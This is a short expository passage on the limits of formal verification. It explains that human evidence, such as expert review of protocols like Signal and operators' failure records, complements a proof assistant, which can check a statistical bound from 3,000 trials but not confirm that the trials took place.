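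Other evidence has to come from people. Independent experts can look for assumptions that the designers forgot, as Cheval and colleagues did for Signal, and operators can keep records of failures in similar systems. A proof assistant can help with the calculations. For example, its kernel can confirm that 3,000 independent trials without a failure support a particular bound on q, but it can't confirm that anyone ran the trials.
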